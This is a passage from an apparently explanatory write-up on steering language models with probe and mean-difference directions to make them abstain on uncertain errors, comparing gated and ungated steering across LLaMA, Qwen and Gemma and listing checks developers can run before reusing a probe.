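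The concept they steered towards was "unknown". They subtracted the average hidden state for questions with at least one correct answer from the average for questions with none. In the second group, the model had declined to answer between 68% and 92% of the questions, so this mean difference mostly separates questions the model declines from questions it can answer. The table shows how much steering raised the share of "I don't know" answers, in percentage points, with equal side effects for all directions:

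| Questions and direction | LLaMA | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain errors, mean difference | 44 | 30 | 18 |
| Confident errors, mean difference | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Correct answers, mean difference | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| Uncertain errors, best probe | 32 | 28 | 18 |
| Uncertain errors, random direction | 7 | 9 | 1 |

Steering along the mean difference turned many uncertain errors into abstentions but left most confident errors in place. A strong push in a random direction also affected uncertain errors far more than confident ones. Uncertain answers therefore seem to change under almost any disturbance, so this pattern doesn't show that the mean difference identifies uncertainty. The mean difference does produce more abstentions than a random direction at the same level of side effects.

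In Qwen and Gemma, the best probe direction for this concept steered nearly as well as the mean difference, so one direction could have worked for both classifying and steering, at least at the layer tested.

Sadeghi and Becker then steered along the mean difference only when the probe's score exceeded a threshold, which they set to flag about a tenth of the questions the model answered correctly. They had decided beforehand that this gate should keep at least 80% of the extra abstentions on uncertain errors while losing at most half as many correct answers as steering without a gate. For comparison, they also tried a gate that replaces the probe with the entropy of the first answer token, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible tokens.

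| Gate and measure | LLaMA | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, abstention gain kept (%) | 65 | 84 | 95 |
| Probe, loss of correct answers remaining (%) | 33 | 29 | 80 |
| Entropy, abstention gain kept (%) | 90 | 76 | 98 |
| Entropy, loss of correct answers remaining (%) | 46 | 43 | 80 |

The probe gate passed only in Qwen, and the entropy gate passed only in LLaMA. Gemma's result depends on a single question, because Gemma lost five correct answers under steering without the gate and four with it.

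A weaker push on every question can also reduce the number of lost correct answers. When Sadeghi and Becker compared the two methods at the same number of lost correct answers, the probe gate raised abstentions on uncertain errors more than the weaker push did in all three models: 29 points against 25 in LLaMA, 25 against 12 in Qwen, and 17 against 15 in Gemma. The gate therefore helped even where it failed the test, but its advantage was large only in Qwen.

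A gate can vary the steering strength instead of just turning steering on or off. *Dr. No* (2026) describes a method for models that process both images and text, in which the steering strength increases smoothly as sparse-autoencoder features associated with abstention become more active. This is meant to keep the model from refusing questions it could answer.

A probe can also be useful when steering fails. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), a probe detected one type of failure with a balanced accuracy of 71.6%, but none of 29 steering configurations corrected it. The probe could still help decide when to withhold an answer. Its AUROC for this was only 0.61, but that was better than five other measures of uncertainty.

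### What to check before reusing a probe

Before steering with a probe's direction, a developer should compare its effect with those of the mean difference and a random direction at the same side effect, measured by divergence. Sadeghi and Becker's procedure requires testing each direction at only a few strengths. They estimate the effects in between by interpolating on the square root of the divergence, which grows roughly in proportion to strength when the push is small. For example, if a direction has an effect of 0.2 at 0.001 nats and 0.4 at 0.004 nats, its estimated effect at 0.00225 nats is 0.3.

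The random direction shows how much of the effect any disturbance would produce. In Qwen, it accounted for 9 of the 30 points that steering towards "unknown" added on uncertain errors. The mean difference shows whether a weak result is due to the probe's direction or to the concept, layer or token. The best token for reading may not be the best one for control, so both directions are worth computing at more than one position.

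The test should also measure the behaviour the developer wants to change, on realistic inputs, and include cases that steering should leave alone. In LLaMA, steering towards "unknown" had a side effect of only 0.0012 nats on neutral text, yet it turned 63 of 845 correct answers into abstentions. If the task has unbalanced labels, the developer should check accuracy separately for each label, because a model that has merely switched to the most common answer will do well on that label and badly on the others.
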